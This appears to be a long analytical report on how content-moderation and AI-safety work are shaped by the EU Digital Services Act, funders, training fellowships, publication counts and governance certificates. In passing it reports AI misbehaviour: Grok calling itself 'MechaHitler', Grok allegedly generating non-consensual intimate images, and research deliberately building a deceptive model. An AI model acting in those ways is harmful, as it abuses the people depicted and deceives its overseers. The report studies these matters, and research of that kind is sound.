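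A researcher who found the entry would learn that YouTube had removed some text on a certain day as harmful speech, but not that the text was a greeting, and so couldn't tell that the removal was a mistake. The database also can't show harmful comments that YouTube left up. It also leaves out the judgement an experienced moderator brings to a case like the greeting. Shulruff and Menking, in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, trace practitioners' expertise to skills such as curiosity and seeking several perspectives, which the form can't record.

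The DSA gives the man in Lisbon the right to appeal. In the law's first two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed 30% of them. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate among all removals could be much lower. Still, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, which required a person or software to review the content again.

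### How complete are the records?

When Keller wrote in October 2024, platforms had filed more than nine billion statements. The public site now counts only the most recent six months. It showed 10.7 billion statements in April 2025, according to the European Commission. By September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion, from 367 platforms, and software alone had made 43% of the decisions. The count fell by almost two-thirds, but abuse and moderation may not have fallen as much, because the Commission revised the categories in July 2025 and platforms differ widely in what they report.

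*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative under its own terms, excluding advertisements, but the database held only 0.17 million. The comment from Lisbon would therefore probably have no entry, although the law requires one.

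X reported in its entries that people had made practically every moderation decision without any software, and on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. Yet X's twice-yearly report was one of the most complete, and they suspect that separate teams at X handle the entries and the report. If so, X could produce a good report about its moderation without fixing its poor entries.

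A correct figure can also give the wrong impression. YouTube reported that its moderation software was 98.9% accurate but had a recall, the share of rule-breaking items it catches, of 0.15%. The two figures could both be true. Most content breaks no rule, so software that never flagged anything would be right nearly all the time. The recall figure may be a mistake, but an official who checked only the accuracy would not see that anything was wrong.

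These gaps weaken one part of Keller's account, in which platforms report "each and every decision" to regulators. In practice, platforms report much less thoroughly. But her worry about paperwork remains, since a team can spend a great deal of time on unreliable records. The European Commission met platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss the category labels and the quality of the data, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

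### What Keller, Citron and Waldman fear

Keller thinks regulators could end up deciding what people may say. The DSA officially leaves rules about lawful speech to the platforms, but a platform that must show a regulator that it has reduced a risk may just remove more posts. Doing more than the law requires in content moderation silences people who have done nothing illegal, whereas in banking or data protection it is often harmless and mostly costs money.

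Keller also worries about the burden of compliance. A moderator at a smaller platform told her that their team spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Another complained that even small experiments now needed a long internal process. Large companies can manage this more easily, and smaller ones may hire the same vendors to do their compliance work. Platforms could then become more alike, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect of organisations that face the same law and hire the same professionals.

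She is also concerned about measurement. Some practitioners expect regulators to focus on how quickly platforms deal with complaints, because speed is easy to count. Moderators under time pressure may then favour rules they can enforce with one click over rules that need several. In the Lisbon case, a moderator with a quota would have little reason to check whether the two men were friends.

Danielle Citron has advised many technology companies, and Ari Waldman has studied from outside how companies turn law into routine. They argue that, despite the layoffs, trust and safety is changing rather than disappearing. A broad effort to make online spaces healthy is becoming one focused on compliance, and paperwork has replaced earlier collaborations on safety. In an earlier draft, quoted in Jackson's *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025), they reason that a safety specialist asks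 how to make a platform safer, while a compliance specialist asks how to satisfy the law. The answers could be the same, but the second question invites "creative lawyering and avoidance".

This closely resembles what Edelman found in American workplaces, where complaint procedures came to stand for fair treatment. Some platforms seem to have complied with the DSA in this way. The DSA requires a user-friendly way to report illegal content, but EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes long and burdensome forms that the organisation believes platforms designed to put people off. A company with such a form can show that it has a reporting system, even if few users complete the form.

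### The case for standard processes

Keller herself defends much of the change. She argues that companies with so much control over people's lives online should answer to the public and to governments, and that they can't do so unless outsiders can see how they make decisions. Otherwise, platforms "can only ever check their own homework". Trujillo and colleagues could expose the gaps in YouTube's records only because the law required YouTube to publish two sets of figures. Under the older system, a lawyer at Google might personally weigh a politician's demand, but a user whose post disappeared had no comparable way to find out what had happened.

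The first audit results also suggest that auditors can judge the substance of a company's decisions as well as check that a procedure exists. Pornhub refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub had still not changed its position, however, and Scott and Jahangir stress that the reports and audits do not establish whether companies keep users safe.

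The Commission's powers go further than the auditors'. It fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. It also obtained commitments from Meta to make it easier for users to report content and challenge decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The employers Edelman studied faced judges who deferred to their procedures. A regulator could prevent the same outcome if it keeps checking whether procedures work and is willing to reject those that don't.

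### Did executives do more damage than regulators?

Jackson thinks Citron and Waldman blame the wrong cause. By September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had rolled back Meta's hate speech rules, Grok had called itself MechaHitler, and teenagers were confiding in chatbots with tragic results. Jackson attributes these harms to executives' apparent lack of concern about the consequences, not to a culture of compliance. He adds that public pressure and the threat of regulation led to many of the field's best achievements, so it seems odd to associate companies' self-governance with better results. Citron and Waldman also support a change to American law that would require platforms to set up reporting and removal procedures, which looks similar to what they criticise in Europe.

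The timing partly supports Jackson. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, Elon Musk began cutting Twitter's staff after buying the company in late 2022, and other companies soon followed, with executives treating trust and safety as a cost. The DSA's database did not open until September 2023, so filling in its forms can't have caused the first cuts.

After attending TSPA's conference in July 2025, the journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that pressure from American conservatives, Musk's example and the DSA had helped turn an idealistic effort to promote human rights into "a dull compliance regime". He had hoped to hear the field's leaders object to their employers' new policies, but the panels covered apps that create fake nude pictures, age checks and moderators' mental health. Although these are serious problems, an employer would have no reason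 to mind anyone discussing them. Newton feared that trust and safety would come to resemble a human resources department, which claims to look after people but mainly protects the company.

Practitioners disagreed about whether this was fair. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, said companies now often asked, "What's the minimum we need to do to avoid fines". Others said that executives were to blame, and that workers who spoke out could lose their careers or face harassment. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued that the work succeeds only out of public view, where staff can press for users' safety inside their companies. An employee of a large platform wrote that the old idealism "did not work", and defended the DSA because it raises the minimum standard without limiting how far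 companies can go beyond it.

These replies are from people who chose to write to a newsletter, so they can't show which view is more common. But the two explanations are compatible. Suppose a team of 100 people has 40 on work the law requires and 60 on everything else. If the company halves the team and keeps all the required work, compliance rises from 40% of the team's effort to 80%, even though no new law has passed and nobody has switched to compliance work. In this example, executives caused the cuts, but the law determined which jobs survived, and without it the company might have cut those 40 jobs too.

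The law still does some harm. The moderators who spoke to Keller said time had shifted from decisions about users' posts to procedures, which is a loss even in a team that keeps all its staff. Finding out how much each cause contributed would require comparing how teams spent their time before and after the DSA, separating companies that made deep cuts from those that didn't.

### Which problems the law adds

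Regulation has also increased the number of problems that companies consider. After the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, most companies began to compare their processes with the guidelines. Snapchat added risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. Google added the use of AI by people thinking about suicide, and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Staff at TSPA's conference told Newton that new laws in America and elsewhere had finally forced their companies to pay attention to child safety.

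However, listing a new risk in an assessment doesn't settle who is responsible for it. X acknowledged in its 2026 assessment that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it discussed this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images without people's consent. X could report the problem while attributing it to other companies' products, much as the professions Gieryn describes protect themselves by placing blame elsewhere.

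Makers of other chatbots will have to write these assessments too. In 2026 the Commission put ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the DSA's extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

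## Who built AI safety careers, and which risks do they lead to?

Online services hired trust and safety staff because they already had users to protect and laws to obey. AI safety began without such an employer. Its founders worried about machines more capable than people when nobody could build one, so no customers were complaining and no regulators were asking for reports. Donors who shared the worry paid for much of the early work, including research, recruitment and training.

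### From a few dozen people to more than a thousand

Long before AI safety was a career, Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer, according to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024). In the 2000s, people who took such warnings seriously met on web forums and in small institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many later recruits came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Some members give great weight to future generations, so they regard human extinction as far worse than any disaster people could recover from.

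The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's largest funder. Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, lasted less than a year. An automated search of safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder in more than ten. Acknowledgements don't show the size of a grant, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff.

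Most of the field's recent papers come from people with no visible tie to these donors. The same search linked five of the nine safety papers from 2019 to a known safety organisation or funder, but only 150 of 954 from 2026. It will have missed some links, but probably too few to reverse the trend. So a few donors strongly influenced who entered the field early on, but they have less direct control over what it publishes now.

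The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. A rough tally of organisations' staff in 2025 gives about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The tally is partly based on guesses from team web pages, and some readers thought it undercounted safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

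80,000 Hours gives much of the credit for this growth to field-building, which means deliberate spending on recruitment, training and institutions. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60% named a field-building project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. The survey could not include people whom such projects had put off, and 80,000 Hours runs one of the projects. But the survey suggests that most people came into AI safety by a route built for that purpose.

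Reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three employers in AI safety, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Governments have set up other employers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### One student's route to a job

Imagine a computer science student who has read a book about superintelligence and wants to help.

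1. The student joins a university AI safety group. There is little selection at this point, but the organisers choose what the group reads.
2. The student takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. They choose the syllabus, and with it the risks and arguments that thousands of newcomers meet first.
3. The student applies for a part-time research project through a programme such as SPAR. A mentor picks applicants who seem able to do the work.
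4. The student applies for a full-time research fellowship such as MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project. These fellowships typically accept fewer than one applicant in twenty. They look for talent in research and a commitment to AI safety.
5. The student applies for a job at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute. A hiring manager looks at the student's research and technical skill, and may know the fellowship or the mentor.

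Students on this route don't have to ask which harm from AI is the worst, because the syllabus suggests an answer early on. After that, they mostly work on questions that more senior people have chosen. Those who find these questions unconvincing can leave, or argue for different ones once they have a job. But a student who wants to study discrimination in housing, for example, would probably see by the second step that this is not the usual route to that work.

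The hiring tests at the last step can be narrower than the job. One applicant for a DeepMind post running experiments with human participants reported that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people. This is a second-hand account of one hiring round, but a company that screens this way will lose some candidates who understand people better than they understand code.

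Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for the field, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. That is more people than seem to have worked in the whole field in 2025. Unless the number of jobs is growing extremely fast, many fellows will have to work elsewhere, and employers will have plenty of candidates to choose from. Yet employers also complain of a shortage. 80,000 Hours reports that some jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few who have what the employer wants, and that those few tend to receive several offers.

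Placement figures are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who have taken part in BlueDot's programmes now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the field had only slightly more than 1,000 people in 2025, nearly all of them would have come through BlueDot, so the field has probably grown since then or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job. Many of these people would have joined anyway. 80,000 Hours allows for this by assuming the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, which would still amount to nearly 100 careers.

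### Where the field's shared beliefs come from

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety come to agree. They call the field an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four sites where its members develop and pass on their ideas.

The first site is online community-building, which includes forums and career advice. On 80,000 Hours, for example, a newcomer can find both the argument that AI may cause a catastrophe and advertisements for jobs preventing one. 80,000 Hours also tells people who want to recruit and train others that dedication to the cause is "critical", because a sincere person will find it easier to inspire others. This is sensible advice for any campaign, but it means the people who introduce newcomers to the field are unlikely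 to be sceptics.

A persuasive forecast can also make some research look urgent and other research look too slow to matter. It turns a vague worry into a date or a probability that people can argue about. 80,000 Hours mentions AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, among the projects that often first introduce people to the subject.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined research papers and prize competitions. Prizes have an unusually direct effect on which problems people work on, because the sponsor writes the question. They can draw in outsiders with no contacts in the field, but those outsiders still have to answer the sponsor's question.

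Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that the field's ideas reach public debate because its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. DiMaggio and Powell expected something similar of people with shared training. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community. AI ethics researchers also have their own conferences, reading lists and funders, so showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require a comparison.

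AI ethics researchers built much of their field in universities, while people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem. The latter group escaped some of academia's bad habits but, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests, perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A student who enters a field through a university department usually has to take courses from people with other interests. The student in the example above could get from the reading group to a job without persuading anyone who doubted that advanced AI was a serious danger.

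### Does the field train too many researchers?

In 2026 the AI safety field will train about 2,000 fellows for research and about 300 for other work. Since 2025 some people in the field have argued that this balance is wrong. They say that leaders of AI safety organisations most need people who can run an organisation, deal with governments or talk to the media, but that nearly every training programme selects for research.

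The critics think this does damage in several ways. Some people who would have been excellent advocates give up after failing to get into a research fellowship. Others never consider advocacy, because the visible rewards all go to researchers. People who do complete a research fellowship have an advantage even when they apply for other jobs, since the fellowship proves that they care about AI safety. For a senior management job, for example, the critics expect an organisation to choose a former research fellow who was later promoted to manage researchers over someone with a business degree and years of experience managing people at a technology company.

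An experienced hiring manager who replied to them would also choose the first candidate, but for a different reason: a technical person can be taught to manage, whereas someone without a technical background may never understand the research well enough to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed. The hiring manager doubted that employers cared as much about proof of commitment as the critics supposed, but admitted that a familiar fellowship helps, because a reader may overlook a candidate whose experience they don't recognise. The fellowship therefore works as a credential, although no association or government made it one.

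The imbalance also has a practical cause. Organisations are reluctant to take on trainees to run their finances or events because poor work there can do real damage, whereas a trainee's poor research mostly wastes a mentor's time.

Prestige probably matters as well. 80,000 Hours points out that being a technical researcher sounds better on a CV than helping to organise a fellowship, and that researchers have publications to show. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for a three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours wants more people to take such jobs, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but an employer's failure to fill a post is fairly direct evidence.

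This affects which problems the field can take on. A researcher trained to run experiments on models will look for harms that such experiments can reveal. Few of these researchers could study how people's habits change over years of using a chatbot, or negotiate an agreement between governments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed experiments in which people judge debates about questions they can't answer alone, to learn how to supervise advanced AI. The few jobs that followed suited someone with a doctorate in experimental psychology or neuroscience who could also program, and there was very little for an anthropologist to apply for.

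### What AI companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one topic. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. Another 19 were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. One was about deliberately creating a small example of a deceptive model in order to study it. None were about the risks of many AI systems interacting, or about keeping a model under control if it has goals its developers didn't intend.

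Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulations, and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with at least two of these. It protects the company's reputation by making chatbots less likely to insult people, and it makes them better at doing what users ask. Research on interactions between many companies' systems offers little of this to any one company. The team predicted that such topics would progress slowly unless governments, universities or philanthropists paid for them.

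Publication counts are an imperfect guide to what companies study, because a company may keep results secret from competitors or attackers. Delaney and colleagues also did not analyse the values of staff and executives. Their counts fit the idea that companies publish what is useful to them, but human feedback may also have been the most promising topic at the time.

Comparing companies with universities helps separate these explanations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. By the end of the period, only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias.

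Strauss and colleagues also searched for research on problems that arise once people are using a system, including persuasion, misinformation, invented facts, and mistakes in medicine and finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these problems. Strauss and colleagues think companies have reasons not to publish bad news about their own products. That is plausible, but university researchers don't have a chatbot to sell, so something else must also be keeping them away from these subjects. Strauss and colleagues suggest lack of access. The companies hold the records of what users ask and what goes wrong, and university researchers can't study them unless the companies release them. More funding alone would therefore not be enough to fix this case of undone science.

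### What the wider field publishes

Silva and Oduro provide a newer and larger count. They identified 2,182 AI safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025 and gave each a main topic. These are the largest topics, together with some that people often associate with catastrophic risk:

| Main topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how a model produces its answers | 761 |
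| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find ways of making it misbehave | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as its developers intend | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make a model harder to fool | 127 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Find ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors | 113 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people in pursuit of a goal | 14 |
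| Dangerous capabilities | Test whether a model could help with serious harm | 11 |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 2 |
| Biorisk | Study AI's contribution to biological threats | 1 |

By this count, only 28 papers, or 1.3%, had one of the last four topics as their main subject, although critics often complain that AI safety is preoccupied with catastrophe. In a separate automated count, which covers three of the conferences and includes papers from 2026, 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4%, fell into the same four groups. That share is about three times as high but still small.

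These figures probably understate how much attention researchers give to catastrophe. Each paper counts under only one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect a deceptive model may count under interpretability. Tests for dangerous capabilities often appear in companies' own reports, which conferences don't publish. Even so, most people who follow the route into AI safety and publish at these conferences will study the general behaviour of language models, work that might help to prevent disasters or smaller problems such as rude replies and bad publicity.

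Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Their rules make this gap larger. They didn't count catastrophic risk by itself, or a general reference to "harmful content", as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could have been left out of the 11%. They also told the model that sorted the papers to put most research on social bias under ethics.

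Their most telling example, which doesn't depend on those rules, concerns the filters and training that developers use to stop models from producing abuse. Several papers found that these measures can harm speakers of African American English. Although safety measures cause this harm, the researchers described it as an ethics problem, so someone who learned about filters only from safety papers might never hear of it.

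Some harms also get little study in either field. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the papers of leading AI conferences for work on deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI, and on addiction to chatbots. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to thinking and mental health. Among all the papers from 2022 to 2025, they found two on addiction and none on deskilling. Companies' technical documents hardly covered these harms either. A keyword search will miss papers that use other terms, such as "over-reliance", but the true number would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that these harms get little study.

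Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons, which they admit rest heavily on their own impressions. The law already requires companies to deal with some other harms. Violent text is easy to recognise in a single reply, while a lost skill shows up only after months of use. Companies want people to use their products, so they gain little by encouraging users to stop. University researchers also tend to follow the companies' lead. The second reason would apply even without a commercial motive, because a researcher who cared only about users' welfare would still find it much quicker to study abusive replies than to follow people for a year.

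### Two fields that rarely write together

AI safety and AI ethics might still cover each other's gaps if their members worked together. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stayed within one camp. In a network linking coauthors, they also found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

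They concluded that contact between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so this pattern is mostly a feature of the network as a whole, which, like most research networks, has a few very well-connected members. The greater distance between the fields is better evidence of a divide.

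AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely write papers together, and they rarely discuss each other's work in depth either. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to judge how papers treated the other field, and checked a sample of its judgements themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Attacks were more than four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers.

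Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their method can't detect a refusal. A paper on how a robot copes with unfamiliar surroundings has no reason to mention discrimination, and most papers in any science ignore most neighbouring work. The two fields come closest on values. Of the papers that tried to combine them, about a third dealt with moral reasoning, for instance by using a training method from AI safety to explore whose values a system should follow. None was about making models robust to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers were.

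### Should "safety" mean preventing any harm?

The division matters partly because governments and companies use the word "safety" to decide what developers have to do, and they use it in conflicting ways. Wang compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a matter of safety and called for independent audits. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A hiring system that rejected black applicants could be unsafe under the first document and fall outside the scope of the second.

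AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to the second. In them, companies typically list dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and state what they will do if a model becomes capable enough to cause them. Most frameworks have no equivalent provisions for discrimination, according to Silva and Oduro, although Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. These frameworks influence which tests a company builds, and so which safety jobs it advertises.

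The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a single, broad definition of AI safety, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but that people in the field often talk and act as though a narrower definition were true. One such definition limits safety to catastrophic harm from future systems, and another treats it as a branch of engineering.

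They argue first that neither definition fits the field's work. Most technical researchers run experiments on today's models, using methods that have no special connection with catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. An engineering definition excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power, although those arguments helped to start the field.

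Second, they argue that a research community that automatically puts catastrophic risks first, instead of ranking projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent, will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm. Such a community may also reward researchers for using the right language. Two teams could run the same experiment, and only the team that linked it to future superintelligence would count as doing AI safety.

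Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad field would give catastrophic risks as much priority as they deserve, in reply to the worry that it would neglect them. Work on extinction would come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't. They conclude that companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, that the two kinds of research should appear at the same conferences, and that funders should support good work even if nobody presents it as a way to avoid disaster.

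The first argument is stronger than the second. The methods do overlap, as the mixture of topics at conferences confirms. But the second argument compares an ideal community with two flawed ones. Nobody can rank projects by the harm they will prevent, so a real funder would have to rely on judgement, and people disagree about how to compare a small chance of extinction with a common injustice. In a broad field, the better-funded side might win these disputes more often.

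Even the broad definition leaves some problems out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy are hard to express in terms of harm, as is justice for people an AI system has already hurt. The complaint that hiring software gives employers too much power over applicants might therefore count as AI safety only if someone restated it as a harm. Similarly, bioethicists asked theologians to express their objections in terms of four principles.

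For these reasons, changing the definition might have less effect than changing who reads the applications. Wang suggests that a vague word is useful because people who disagree about what safety means can still work together under that name. The disagreement is also unresolved. The British and American institutes both had "safety" in their names until their governments removed it.

### The case for specialising

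Many people in AI safety would accept that their field is narrow and say that it ought to be. Concern about AI safety came before the funding for it. The early writers on the subject had little prospect of a career in it, and the few dozen people who worked on it full time in 2017 could have found better-paid jobs elsewhere in the AI industry. Most of them had already chosen the problem, and donors let them make a career of it.

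Specialising was also a deliberate choice. An effective altruist choosing where to work asks how serious a problem is, how much progress people can make on it, and how many others are already trying. Discrimination by software is serious, but civil rights lawyers, courts, regulators and journalists all had some responsibility for discrimination before AI ethics existed. Hardly anyone had the job of preventing people from losing control of advanced AI. On this reasoning, one more researcher would make a bigger difference working on loss of control, even if both problems mattered equally. Society already divides other risks among specialists in this way. Earthquake specialists, for example, are not expected to study house fires.

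Unlike most harms, a catastrophe may also leave people no second chance. Courts and regulators usually act after somebody has been hurt, and they improve the rules as they learn. That approach can work for a biased hiring system, although it harms the people the system rejects in the meantime, but it cannot work for extinction, so prevention has to start before anyone is hurt. The physicist Max Tegmark made this point when an interviewer asked about present dangers such as surveillance, saying that after extinction the other issues would "cease to even matter".

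Finally, the donors' money may have widened the range of research rather than narrowed it. Customers don't pay for protection against an unlikely disaster that would affect everyone, and a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind its rivals. Delaney and colleagues did their analysis partly to help funders find work that companies would neglect. Unlike the heart drug companies, these donors look for serious questions that nobody has a commercial reason to answer.

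This is a good defence of having a field devoted to catastrophic risk, but it explains much less about what the field's members do from day to day. Someone who believes that AI might destroy humanity still has to choose between working on interpretability, biological threats and the behaviour of many interacting systems. Mentors, vacancies and companies' needs may all influence that choice.

The argument from neglect also has to change as the field grows. Safety has overtaken ethics in Silva and Oduro's count, so a newcomer can no longer assume that safety is the more neglected field. Defenders of the argument can reply that the AI industry is growing faster still, and that the number of papers is a poor guide to how much work the problem needs. But someone choosing by neglect would now compare particular problems rather than whole fields. They might well choose to study how many AI systems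 could go wrong together, the main subject of 19 papers, over interpretability, which has 761.

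## What do certificates and audits do to the list of problems?

AI safety's research fellowships became credentials by accident, but other organisations have begun to design credentials for AI work deliberately. Some are for AI governance, the job of making sure that an organisation's use of AI follows the law and its own policies. Others are for AI assurance, the work of measuring, evaluating and reporting whether an AI system deserves trust, which often involves an outside firm. An audit is a formal kind of assurance in which someone checks a system or company against set criteria. Before anyone can certify a person or audit a system, someone has to write down what the work includes, and that written description makes it unusually easy to see which problems are missing.

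### How a syllabus is made

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is the largest association of people who look after personal data for organisations. It now offers a certificate in AI governance as well, which works in stages:

1. Experts write a "body of knowledge", a list of what a practitioner should know. IAPP published its list before the exam and the training course. It drew up the list with the advisory board of its own AI Governance Center, according to IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024).
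2. The organisers decide how many exam questions each part of the list gets.
3. Candidates sit the exam. It lasts two and three-quarter hours and has 85 questions that count towards the score, plus 15 that don't. IAPP advises candidates to sign up for its training "right away".
4. Employers who want a quick check on applicants ask for the certificate.
5. Anything that isn't on the list becomes optional. Candidates can still read about it, but in their own time, and a recruiter will not see that they did.

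A subject with one question is worth roughly 1.2% of the marks, so a busy candidate could skip it and still pass.

The current syllabus has four parts. One covers the foundations of AI governance, including the kinds of harm AI can do and the usual principles of responsible AI. The others cover laws and standards, governing the development of AI systems, and governing their use. No part is mainly about the people who label training data, AI's energy use, loss of control over advanced systems, or whether anyone should build a particular technology.

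The syllabus used to have seven parts, the last of which covered unresolved issues and concerns. IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* describes the change from seven parts to four as condensing, so some of the old material probably moved elsewhere. IAPP still expects certified people to know about "debated issues surrounding AI governance", but these no longer have their own part.

An exam has to leave most things out, and compliance officers need to know the law. IAPP also planned to review the syllabus every six months, so it can grow. One recent addition was AI legislation other than the European Union's AI Act, added because legislatures had passed it. If that is typical, a harm gets into the syllabus most easily after politicians have acted on it, which is late for anyone hoping that professionals will notice new harms first.

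IEEE, an engineering association that also writes technical standards, sells a certificate in AI ethics. IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes a course on fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, and how to apply them at every stage from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. Candidates learn to detect bias, and to work out whom a system affects and how it might hurt them while developers can still change the system. IEEE therefore seems to put less weight on law than IAPP does and more on the people affected. But an impact assessment starts once somebody has proposed a system, so neither certificate prepares people to ask which systems a company should propose. IEEE tells employers that its training reduces legal and reputational risk, but it gives no figures showing that people with the certificate prevent more harm than people without it.

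### The case for professionalising, from a seller of certificates

IAPP bases its case for an AI governance profession on what happened in privacy. That field was already growing quickly when European data protection law began to require many organisations to appoint a qualified person. Demand then rose so steeply that organisations were still trying to fill these roles long after the law took effect, and IAPP estimates that the worldwide shortage is probably still tens of thousands of people. It expects AI governance to need hundreds of thousands. IAPP argues for training them before the laws arrive to avoid the same delay, because rules are "reduced to just words" without people to apply them.

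IAPP sells memberships, courses and exams, and it wants lawmakers to recognise qualified professionals, which would increase demand for all three. This is close to what Larson called a professional project. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, because a law protects people only if someone knows how to apply it. The argument's bigger weakness is its comparison with privacy, where IAPP itself attributes part of the growth in work to decades of consensus on common principles. People who work on AI agree much less about which harms matter most. If a profession trains its staff before that question is settled, the people who write the syllabus may decide it by default.

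Privacy staff and lawyers already do much of the work of AI governance. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Privacy departments had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, legal and compliance departments in another 22%, and ethics and compliance departments in 6%. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, ran the survey, so it may have reached more privacy staff than a random sample would. The researchers judged how well developed a company's programme was by asking questions such as whether respondents felt confident of complying with the AI Act and whether their budget was adequate. Respondents could answer yes to both without knowing whether their company's AI had hurt anyone.

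### Why Britain chose to certify people first

The British government wants to create a profession of AI assurance, partly because it hopes to profit from one. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that over 524 companies operate in the British market, although it also cites an official estimate of 161 assurance firms based in the country. It values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and says this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Forecasts vary widely. In a later announcement, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, cites both the £18.8 billion figure and a prediction of six-fold growth from techUK, a trade association, which would mean about £6 billion.

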